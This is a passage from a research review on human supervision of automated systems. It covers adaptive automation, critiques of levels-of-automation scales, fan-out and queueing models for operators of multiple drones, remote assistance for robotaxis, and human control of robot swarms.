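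*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found a somewhat different pattern. Overall performance tended to be better when the system changed the level of automation, while trust and situation awareness tended to be higher when the operator did. The studies disagreed about which produced less workload. They also suggested that operators who can choose the level prefer low or intermediate ones and change them as little as possible. Such operators never learn what the higher levels can do, and may ask for help too late.

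Training might change these habits. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people judge ship movements with a machine-learning aid. During training, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both but still performed better than on unaided trials. That comparison shows that people benefited from the aid they chose to use, but it does not isolate the effect of the training.

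A system can also propose each change and leave the decision to the operator. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator. A model of the tasks in progress estimated their workload. When the estimate crossed an upper or lower limit, the system picked a task to automate or hand back. In half the sessions it made the change itself, and in the other half it lit a switch and let the aviator decide.

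Aviators scored higher on questions about what was going on when they, rather than the system, controlled the changes in automation. With a plain display, they averaged 0.85 out of 1 when they had control and 0.70 when the system did. With a display that also showed the system's estimates and thresholds, the averages were 0.82 and 0.57. Having to decide did not significantly change workload. However, one of the questions was which tasks the computer had recently taken over, which is easier to answer for someone who made that change. Aviators who had the choice also spent less time looking at the automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but the automation was designed to score only 80% to 85% on each task, so the aviators could equally have been complacent.

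Vogl and colleagues also recommend the plain display, partly because they say it helped aviators anticipate what would happen next. But the average anticipation scores they report were lower with the plain display (0.21 and 0.36) than with the fuller one (0.72 and 0.54).

Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) pooled 35 studies and reported a moderate improvement in performance (a standardised effect of about 0.35) and a larger reduction in workload (about 0.50). These figures deserve little weight because the paper does not list the studies. It also combines changes made by systems with changes made by operators and compares them with a mixture of fixed automation and manual work, so the results may partly reflect the benefit of having any automation at all.

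### The case against levels

Adaptive automation still needs levels to switch between. Sidney Dekker and David Woods had criticized thinking in levels in 2002, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for the Fitts list, from "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that the list and the later scales share the mistaken assumption that a designer can move a function from a person to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. In practice, the person's job changes. When a computer starts choosing turns for aircraft, for instance, the controller has to learn when its choices are poor, and can make a new mistake by accepting a poor one. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work together, and thought that asking who does what distracted from this.

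This criticism applies better to the Fitts list than to the 2000 model, whose design procedure includes checking how each choice changes the operator's work. But the procedure treats those changes as consequences of the chosen levels and includes little advice about how the person and the machine should communicate.

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, wrote that the use of levels "as a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap has been unproductive" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). The board told the department to abandon them. It wanted each programme to state which mental tasks and responsibilities belonged to people and which to computers, and to recognise that the division might vary between phases of a mission and ranks of command.

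Some airlines reached a similar conclusion from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics in the nuclear simulator dispute, quote a 2013 report by a working group of the Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines used cockpit automation. Several airlines had started with policies that defined a simple hierarchy of levels, but found that no such hierarchy existed because pilots select features independently. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows the pilot how to move them, an autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management system works out the route. These four features can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Flying by hand with the autothrottle on is neither more nor less automated than using the autopilot and setting the power by hand. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

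Jamieson and Skraaning also report that a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone in the room found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence against levels. The airlines' experience is a stronger objection, because they had trained crews with levels and flown with them, but it applies mainly to using a single scale of levels for a whole cockpit. A designer could still give each feature its own level, although Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this tends to produce a separate description of every situation and no general predictions.

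### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed interdependence analysis, an alternative that begins with how people and machines depend on each other. Designers break a job into subtasks and assess whether the robot or person performing each one can do it alone and reliably, and whether the other could help. They mark the answers with colours. For the performer, green means able to do the whole subtask, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means in need of help, and red means unable. For the helper, green means that help could improve efficiency, yellow that it could improve reliability, orange that it is necessary, and red that no help is possible. The designers repeat the analysis with the roles reversed.

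Each useful form of help creates interface requirements, which fall under three headings. Observability means each side can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the situation. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

For example, a humanoid robot might have to walk across a pile of concrete blocks while an operator watches from another room. A simplified analysis with the robot as performer might look like this.

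| Subtask | The robot alone | The operator's possible help | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the ground | Yellow: measures shapes well but may not recognise a loose block | Yellow: can spot loose blocks in the camera picture | Observability: the robot's scan and the camera picture, side by side |
| Choose where to step | Yellow: usually plans good footsteps | Yellow: can correct a bad one | Predictability: the planned footsteps, shown before the robot moves. Directability: a way to move a single footstep |
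| Take the step and balance | Green: makes corrections in fractions of a second | Red: too slow to help | Observability: a warning if the foot slips, so that the operator can help with the next step |

On the ten-level scale, this arrangement would be level 5 if the robot proposes a path and walks when the operator approves. A much worse interface, with only a message that a path is ready and buttons to accept or reject it, would also be level 5. With that interface, the operator could not notice that the fourth footstep was on a loose block, or move that footstep without rejecting the whole path. The analysis shows the designer why the operator needs to be able to do both, and why a button for correcting the robot's balance would be useless.

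Johnson's group used this approach for its entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots, and came second in the 2015 finals. Its operators could inspect the planned footsteps on a three-dimensional view of the terrain and adjust them before the robot walked. The result shows that a strong team found the method practical, though the team's skill at making robots walk surely mattered too. The colours are the designers' own judgements, so if designers wrongly think that an operator can spot a loose block on camera, they will produce a poor interface even if the table looks neat. The method also does not estimate how long the operator will take or how many checks a person can do before getting tired.

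### Control and automation on separate axes

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has a different objection to the ten levels, which is that putting them on a single line means more automation must bring less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, each running from low to high, which gives four regions.

A clock or a mousetrap has little automation and little human control. Bicycles and pianos have high human control and low automation because people enjoy the skill of using them. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody could react in time. Shneiderman is most interested in systems where both are high. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. He recommends this combination for complex, poorly understood tasks, and expects some of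 them to need less human control as they become more standardised.

He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that pilots' manuals did not describe and that pilots had not learned to override. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. On many jets, for example, an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

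Shneiderman's two axes are useful because they show that designers don't always have to give up human control to gain automation. But his examples work largely because the person and the machine control different things. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot steadies the instrument. When the decision is whether an aircraft turns left or right, giving the computer final authority still takes it away from the controller. Sheridan and Verplank had limited their scale to a single decision of this kind, and many of the later objections apply to its use for whole jobs. Shneiderman also gives no way to measure either axis, so two designers may disagree about where a system belongs.

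Critics of levels disagree about what should replace them. Johnson and Bradshaw treat people and machines as members of a team, each able to direct the other. Shneiderman thinks computers should be tools that people operate and take responsibility for, and that calling them teammates leads designers to overlook what makes computers useful.

### Kaber's defence

David Kaber, who had built one of the ten-level scales with Endsley, defended levels in 2018. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, that much of the work had used artificial tasks, and that a framework is of little use to designers if it does not match how people perform. But he argued that levels still raise the right questions about how much to automate and how this affects the operator. He wanted finer-grained models that would predict performance better, and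 thought it unwise to discard the existing ones before the critics had a suitable replacement. He also noted that the car industry had recently adopted its own set of levels.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a tool that predicts poorly is not useful just because nobody has a better one. They doubted that more detailed models would help, since these would need large amounts of data on human performance that the field had failed to collect in 65 years. They also thought that the focus on levels kept researchers from asking other questions. While planning a highly automated nuclear plant, for example, they had needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that communicated on behalf of all of them, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should do this. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

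Kaber's point about a replacement is still fair. Interdependence analysis can show a designer that the operator needs to see and move a footstep, and Shneiderman's axes can suggest that more automation need not mean less control. Neither predicts how much slower an operator will be to take over after an hour of watching. Levels were supposed to allow such predictions, but the predictions have been unreliable outside simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning propose building prototypes and testing them in realistic simulators. This gives a designer better evidence about a particular control room, but someone must first pay to build a version of it.

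## How many vehicles one operator can supervise, from 2002

A level of automation describes one machine and its operator. In the early 2000s, military planners and robotics researchers began to ask how many machines one person could run. A drone often needed several operators at the time, and *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a military effort to save staff by having one operator control several drones. Greater robot autonomy also left operators with free time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) observed a trend toward using that time to manage more robots in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*.

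Results from simulator studies vary widely. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites experiments in which one person controlled one to twelve drones, or one to eight ground robots, with various levels of automation. A planner with a new vehicle needs some way to predict how many one operator can supervise.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

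In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one operator can supervise. Their paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, starts from how long a robot can work without its operator. Neglect time is how long after the operator's last instruction the robot's performance stays above an acceptable minimum. Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever compass direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

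If the neglect time ($NT$) is 60 seconds and the interaction time ($IT$) is 10 seconds, the robot takes up 10 of every 70 seconds, or one seventh of the operator's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run at acceptable performance, is the inverse of that fraction:

$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

In this example, one operator can supervise seven robots. The operator helps each for 10 seconds in turn, and by the time the other six have had their turns, the first has been running for 60 seconds and needs help again.

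Olsen and Goodrich wrote the formula with "interaction effort" instead of interaction time, because most of the work is thinking, and nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. They suggested measuring fan-out and calculating the effort from it. An experimenter can measure fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or by giving the operator too many robots and counting how many are working on average. If an operator keeps five of these robots working, the effort is $60/(5-1) = 15$ seconds per robot, even if the operator uses the controls for only 10 seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood applied the same idea using a robot's activity time.

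A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Halving the robot's speed doubles the time it takes to reach the next obstacle, which raises fan-out from 7 to 13, but thirteen slow robots cover no more ground than seven fast ones. Olsen and Goodrich also imagined a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gained nothing. Neglect time also depends partly on the operator, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

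### Three kinds of waiting

The formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell argued that vehicles often have to wait, and that waiting is dangerous for an aircraft over hostile territory. They distinguished three causes of waiting.

A vehicle waits during an interaction, while the operator works out what is wrong and enters a command. This may take a moment when the operator is steering by hand, but much longer when a drone needs a new mission. A vehicle also waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another one, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. Finally, a vehicle waits if the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help, a delay that can last from seconds to minutes.

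Interaction time already includes the wait during the interaction. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added only the other two, together called $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With 60 seconds of neglect time, 10 of interaction time and 5 of waiting time, fan-out is $60/15 + 1 = 5$ vehicles. Without the waiting time, it would be $60/10 + 1 = 7$.

The time a vehicle waits because the operator hasn't noticed its problem is likely to grow with the number of vehicles. If an operator checks the vehicles in rotation and spends 3 seconds on each, a problem that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of 6 seconds with four vehicles and 18 seconds with twelve. In practice the delay will be longer, because the operator stops checking whenever a vehicle needs help, and this happens more often with more vehicles.

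### The operator as a server in a queue

Queueing theory, which engineers use to plan telephone exchanges and repair shops, can estimate how long vehicles wait for the operator's attention. It treats the operator as the server and the vehicles as customers. Utilisation is the share of time the operator is busy.

The simplest model lets neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (technically, they follow exponential distributions). For $N$ vehicles, with $r = IT/NT$, the operator's utilisation $U$ and the average wait in the queue $W$ are

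$$U = 1 - \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N}\frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\,r^k\right]^{-1} \qquad W = \frac{N\cdot IT}{U} - NT - IT$$

For vehicles with 60 seconds of neglect and 10 of interaction, the results are as follows.

| Vehicles | Operator's utilisation | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 74% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 35 seconds |

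With seven vehicles, the number the original formula allows, each vehicle waits longer for the operator's attention than the operator takes to help it. A queue forms because several vehicles sometimes need help at once, while at other times none do. The revised formula treats the wait as a fixed input, but the table shows that it depends on the number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell offered their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

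An operator also needs some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell report that in several studies performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With 70% as the limit, the operator in the table should supervise five vehicles.

In one of those studies, published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain examined the supervision of missiles that can be redirected in flight. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, reassigning them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The limit was much higher than in most drone experiments because the missiles flew themselves. The 70% rule is useful for a first estimate, but utilisation does not distinguish an operator busy with one long problem from one switching between twenty short ones.

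Researchers later applied queueing models to mixed fleets. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which one person supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles at once.

### Consent and exception

Designers can shorten interactions by letting vehicles make more of the decisions. Under management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a vehicle acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time.

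The difference matters most when the operator is busy, so it matters more as the fleet grows. With the ten vehicles in the table, problems wait in the queue for 35 seconds on average. If the operator has only 30 seconds to veto an action, many actions will go ahead before the operator has looked at them.

In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people used these methods to search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The drones' decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two methods. However, operators with at most four drones probably had time to consider each proposal, so the result may not apply to a much larger fleet.

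Cummings and Mitchell tested management by exception in a harder task. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but each target had a time window, and the plan kept changing. Each participant did one half-hour session with seven changes and one with thirteen. The computer's help with the schedule came in four versions, with three participants using each:

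- The manual version listed targets and arrival times in a table.
- The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- The "superactive" version used the plain timeline and armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

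The active and superactive versions shortened the waits during interactions. But across all versions, waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits during interactions and 35 for waits in the queue. Waits from lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the session with fewer changes and 72% in the other.

The active version did not work as its designers had hoped. Its recommendations sometimes created a new conflict in the schedule while removing another. Operators with nothing else to do became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. Problems then piled up late in the busier session. By the revised formula, these operators could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

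When Cummings and Mitchell added the measured waits to the formula for the busier session, the predicted number of drones fell least under management by exception, by 36%, and by as much as 67% under the other versions. Automatic firing therefore saved operators some work, but they still had to notice when a drone was flying into danger or would miss its time window.

With three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. The measure of lost awareness may include time that operators spent silently thinking about the problem, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded it whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Fan-out measures only whether vehicles get attention in time, so an operator who approves every strike at a glance will have a short interaction time and a high fan-out.

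### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that trouble with one vehicle makes trouble with another no more likely. But vehicles share roads, weather and software. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo later said that many cars had asked at about the same time, creating a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. An average rate of requests would not have predicted the backlog, because it depended on how many requests came at once.

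The assumption of independence also fails when vehicles work together. They may get in each other's way, as Olsen and Goodrich's robots do if they all start in the same corner. Sometimes cooperation helps, since an operator may be able to give one command to a whole group.

Fan-out also assumes a constant interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich expected it to rise with the number of robots, because the operator first has to decide which robot to help, and that takes longer when there are more of them. The computer can make this choice, but a poor rule causes new problems. For example, if it always presents the robot making the least progress, it will keep returning the operator to one that should be abandoned because its wheel is broken.

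Switching between vehicles takes time too. An operator who turns from one robot to another has to work out where the second one is, what is around it and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought switching time was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. A screen that shows what lies beside and behind each robot would help, because the operator would not have to remember it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching time separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation.

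### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies now run the largest test of these ideas. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. The companies described similar jobs but disclosed little about staffing.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? | Staffing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No | Two sites, no numbers |
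| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | No | "A relatively small number" at one site |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | One site, no numbers |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | US sites, no numbers |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Two sites, no numbers |
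| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, except for an emergency tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 vehicles |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | Several US sites, no numbers |

Vehicles typically request help when they meet something unusual, such as an unexpected road closure. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote specialist to a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and if nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Sheridan and Verplank had described the same approach for undersea robots, which had a slow communication link. According to Waymo's letter, remote driving would be much more sensitive to delay than giving advice. Waymo's messages take about 150 milliseconds one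 way between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies whose reply allows even a rough ratio. Its letter and its *Advice, not control* (2026) both give about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. That ratio counts every vehicle in the fleet, including any that are parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police. In the letter, Waymo withholds its own operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential.

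The figures are also from February. By late November the fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date for 20,000. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer, because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. Motional's reply makes such progress plausible, since it reports that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. But this is a share of all interactions, so it does not show how far the total has fallen.

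The 43 vehicles per agent are not a fan-out in Olsen and Goodrich's sense, because no Waymo agent is responsible for particular cars. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool for the next, which may come from any car. Most of the time the car resolves the problem before the agent replies. Because the cars request help themselves, agents do not have to notice when one is in trouble, which removes the largest source of waiting in the drone experiment. The system instead depends on each car detecting when it needs help. Waymo's November recall followed cases in which its cars had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A remote agent can prevent such mistakes only if the car requests help first.

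The ratio is also a poor measure of how often the cars need people. Suppose each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time. Seventy agents could then answer about 5,900 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the staff could handle a request every four miles. If the real rate is one every forty miles, the same staff spend most of their time waiting. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help.

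Companies can manage the queue even when the rate is uncertain. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time. If they become too busy, it brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. A drone operator in the middle of a mission can't reduce the number of vehicles in this way.

Every company also told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubted this in its report, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is less protected against a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. Agents who answer quickly can support more cars, but they have less time to notice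 a stop sign.

At the end of March 2026, Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, to investigate the companies' remote operations. At the time, no federal standard specified how quickly remote assistants had to respond or what qualifications they needed.

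## Human control of robot swarms, 2012 to 2026

Fan-out limits how many vehicles one operator can supervise when each needs separate attention. Roboticists have tried to get around this limit by sending one command to a whole group. A swarm is a group of many robots whose collective behaviour comes from local rules. Each robot reacts to its neighbours and surroundings without waiting for individual orders. If the rules work well, steering a hundred robots should take little more effort than steering ten.

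### How effort grows with the number of robots

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) uses notation from computer science to describe how quickly an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. If the robots work independently and each needs the same attention, effort is proportional to $n$, written $O(n)$. An operator who takes five seconds to give a robot a new destination needs 50 seconds for ten robots and more than eight minutes for a hundred. If one command serves the whole group, effort is constant, written $O(1)$. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same few seconds for ten robots or a hundred, if the robots divide up the area and avoid collisions by themselves.

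The operator's effort can also grow faster than the number of robots if the operator has to manage how the robots affect each other. When several robots push a heavy box, a change to one may require changes to the others. Ten robots make 45 pairs in which one robot could get in the other's way, and a hundred make 4,950.

Most missions need more than one command. An operator who wants to search two buildings and guard a road has to split the swarm into three groups, each of which needs attention much as a single vehicle does. The operator's effort therefore grows with the number of groups rather than the number of robots, and it grows faster if the groups interfere with each other.

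### The flocking rules

Craig Reynolds wrote the best-known set of local rules in 1987, to animate flocks of birds. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, use a version in which each robot $i$, at position $p_i$ and with velocity $v_i$, repeatedly changes its velocity by

$$\Delta v_i = w_s\underbrace{\sum_{j}\frac{p_i-p_j}{|p_i-p_j|}}_{\text{separation}} + w_a\underbrace{(\bar{v}_i-v_i)}_{\text{alignment}} + w_c\underbrace{(\bar{p}_i-p_i)}_{\text{cohesion}}$$

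The sum runs over the neighbours $j$ that the robot can sense, and $\bar{v}_i$ and $\bar{p}_i$ are those neighbours' average velocity and position. The weights $w$ set how strongly each rule acts.

Separation pushes the robot away from each neighbour, with the same strength at any distance. Alignment turns it towards its neighbours' average velocity. Cohesion pulls it towards their average position, and pulls harder the farther away that position is.

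When only two robots move side by side at a distance $d$, separation pushes each one outward with strength $w_s$, and cohesion pulls it inward with strength $w_c d$. The two balance when $d = w_s/w_c$. If $w_s$ is 2 and $w_c$ is 0.5, the robots settle four metres apart, although no rule specifies that distance. The rules also don't give the flock a destination. An operator can set a destination or change the spacing without addressing any particular robot.

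### Four ways to steer

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of controlling a swarm into four types.

| Method | What the operator does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | Switches the swarm between ready-made behaviours, such as gathering or spreading out | Predicting what the behaviour will do here, and when to switch |
| Setting parameters | Changes a number in the rules, such as the cohesion weight | The effect on the group is indirect and may be surprising |
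| Changing the environment | Places real or virtual markers that nearby robots react to | The operator must think about places, not robots |
| Guiding leaders | Steers a few robots, which influence the rest | The influence takes time to spread and may weaken on the way |

Selecting robots and giving them a behaviour seems to be the easiest method for beginners. In *Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013), people directed a swarm that gathered information from targets appearing around a map. They either selected robots and gave them a behaviour, or placed virtual beacons that gave a behaviour to any robot in range. The study had 32 participants and seven behaviours, including stopping, gathering, spreading out and moving in a given direction, according to Kolling's lecture slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction*. Untrained people did better by selecting robots than by placing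 beacons.

Markers in the environment have the advantage that the work of placing them depends on the size of the area, not the number of robots. Kolling and colleagues' survey cites a simulation in which operators used virtual scent trails to control up to 50,000 robots. Few researchers have tested whether people can steer a swarm by setting its parameters, which designers mostly choose before the swarm is in use.

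Work on leaders has focused on how the rest of the swarm should respond to them. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared two rules. Under the first, each robot copied the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that had already copied it. Under the second, each robot matched the average speed and direction of all its neighbours. Copying gave the operator much better control, but averaging kept the swarm better connected and had some advantages at low speeds.

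The number of leaders matters too. *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) tested an algorithm that picked leaders so that every robot was at most one, two or three links away from one, where a link joins two neighbouring robots. People reached many fewer goals when the limit rose from one link to two, which allowed fewer leaders, but raising it to three made no further significant difference. They did just as well when the display gave them less information about the swarm. In an experiment in Kolling and colleagues' survey, operators who saw only the swarm's centre and average direction also performed about as well as those who saw every robot. An operator's display may therefore not need to show more information as the swarm grows.

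### Neglect benevolence

Fan-out assumes that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm may perform better for a while if left alone, because its members need time to agree after each command. This effect is called neglect benevolence, and it means that a command given before the swarm has settled leads to worse performance than waiting would have.

For example, three robots are moving side by side, two metres apart, at half a metre per second. Each can sense neighbours up to four metres away. The operator orders them north, but their compasses are poor, so the left robot heads 60 degrees left of north, the middle one heads north, and the right one heads 60 degrees right of north. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and those of the neighbours it can sense. The left robot averages −60 and 0 to get −30, and the right robot averages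 60 and 0 to get 30, so their errors halve with each update.

Suppose the operator sees the robots spreading apart after two seconds and repeats the order. Each robot reads its faulty compass again and returns to its original error.

| Seconds since the first order | Outer robots' error if left alone | Distance to the middle robot | Outer robots' error if the order is repeated | Distance to the middle robot |
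|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 2.0 m | 60° | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 30° | 2.9 m | 60° | 2.9 m |
| 4 | 15° | 3.4 m | 30° | 3.9 m |
| 6 | 7.5° | 3.7 m | 30° | 4.4 m |
| 8 | 3.75° | 3.8 m | 30° | 4.9 m |

If the operator waits, the gap levels off at just under four metres and the robots travel north together. If the operator repeats the same correct order without waiting, the outer robots drift out of range before they have corrected their course. They can no longer average their headings with other robots, so they keep their 30-degree error and the swarm breaks up.

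The speed, the sensing range and the averaging every two seconds come from an experiment in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012). In the experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. People could send the robots in a chosen direction, stop them, or switch on rules that kept them from getting too close together or too far apart. In one condition, every message took ten seconds each way, so an operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command.

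With the delay, people gave about 18 direction commands instead of 28, and the swarm stayed significantly better connected, as neglect benevolence predicts. But they found 16.7 targets on average, compared with 19.9 without the delay. When the display also showed the robots' predicted positions, people still gave few commands and found 18.9 targets. Frequent commands seem to make a swarm less connected, but the experiment does not show that operators who wait find more targets. The delay made people wait but also hid what the robots were doing, and these two effects worked against each other.

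Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of systems with linear dynamics and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a swarm form one shape and decided when to order a second, aiming to have the second completed as early as possible. Ordering it immediately was not always best. With practice, participants came close to the best time, and displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement could help.

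### How much the swarm should decide

Kolling and colleagues place swarms at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. Nobody approves the small adjustments a robot makes in response to its neighbours, but the operator, an algorithm or both must still choose where the swarm goes.

Whether autonomy or human control works better seems to depend on the terrain. In the 2013 experiment with beacons, a simple autonomous swarm beat human operators in open spaces, but people adapted better to maps with obstacles. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) let people use an algorithm that spread the robots out and also send robots to points they chose themselves. On maps with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human direction was necessary, but too much made performance worse.

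*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three levels of autonomy. Twenty people with no experience of swarms supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 targets among obstacles. In the manual condition, they chose the swarm's direction. In the autonomous one, a search algorithm chose it and they only watched. In the mixed one, either could be in charge. If the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the last 15 seconds, a warning appeared. If this continued for ten seconds, the system recommended a switch between human and algorithm. If the person did not act within another ten seconds, the system made the switch itself. People could switch, or switch back, at any time.

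| | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 100 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Average trust during the task, from −10 to 10 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Workload was much lower in the autonomous condition than in the manual and mixed conditions, which were similar. Nam and colleagues suggest that people trusted the autonomous swarm less because they disliked having no control over it. The autonomous swarm also found the fewest targets, so the lower trust may have been justified. The mixed condition probably did worse than the manual one because it started under autonomous control, which was worse at searching, and sometimes returned to it. With a better algorithm, the order might reverse.

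Nam and colleagues also report that trust followed performance more closely when people only watched. They take this as a sign of better awareness, contrary to earlier work on automation. But the average correlation between trust and performance was only 0.14 in the autonomous condition, compared with −0.08 in the manual one, and trust is an indirect measure of what people notice, so this is weak evidence against the out-of-the-loop problem.

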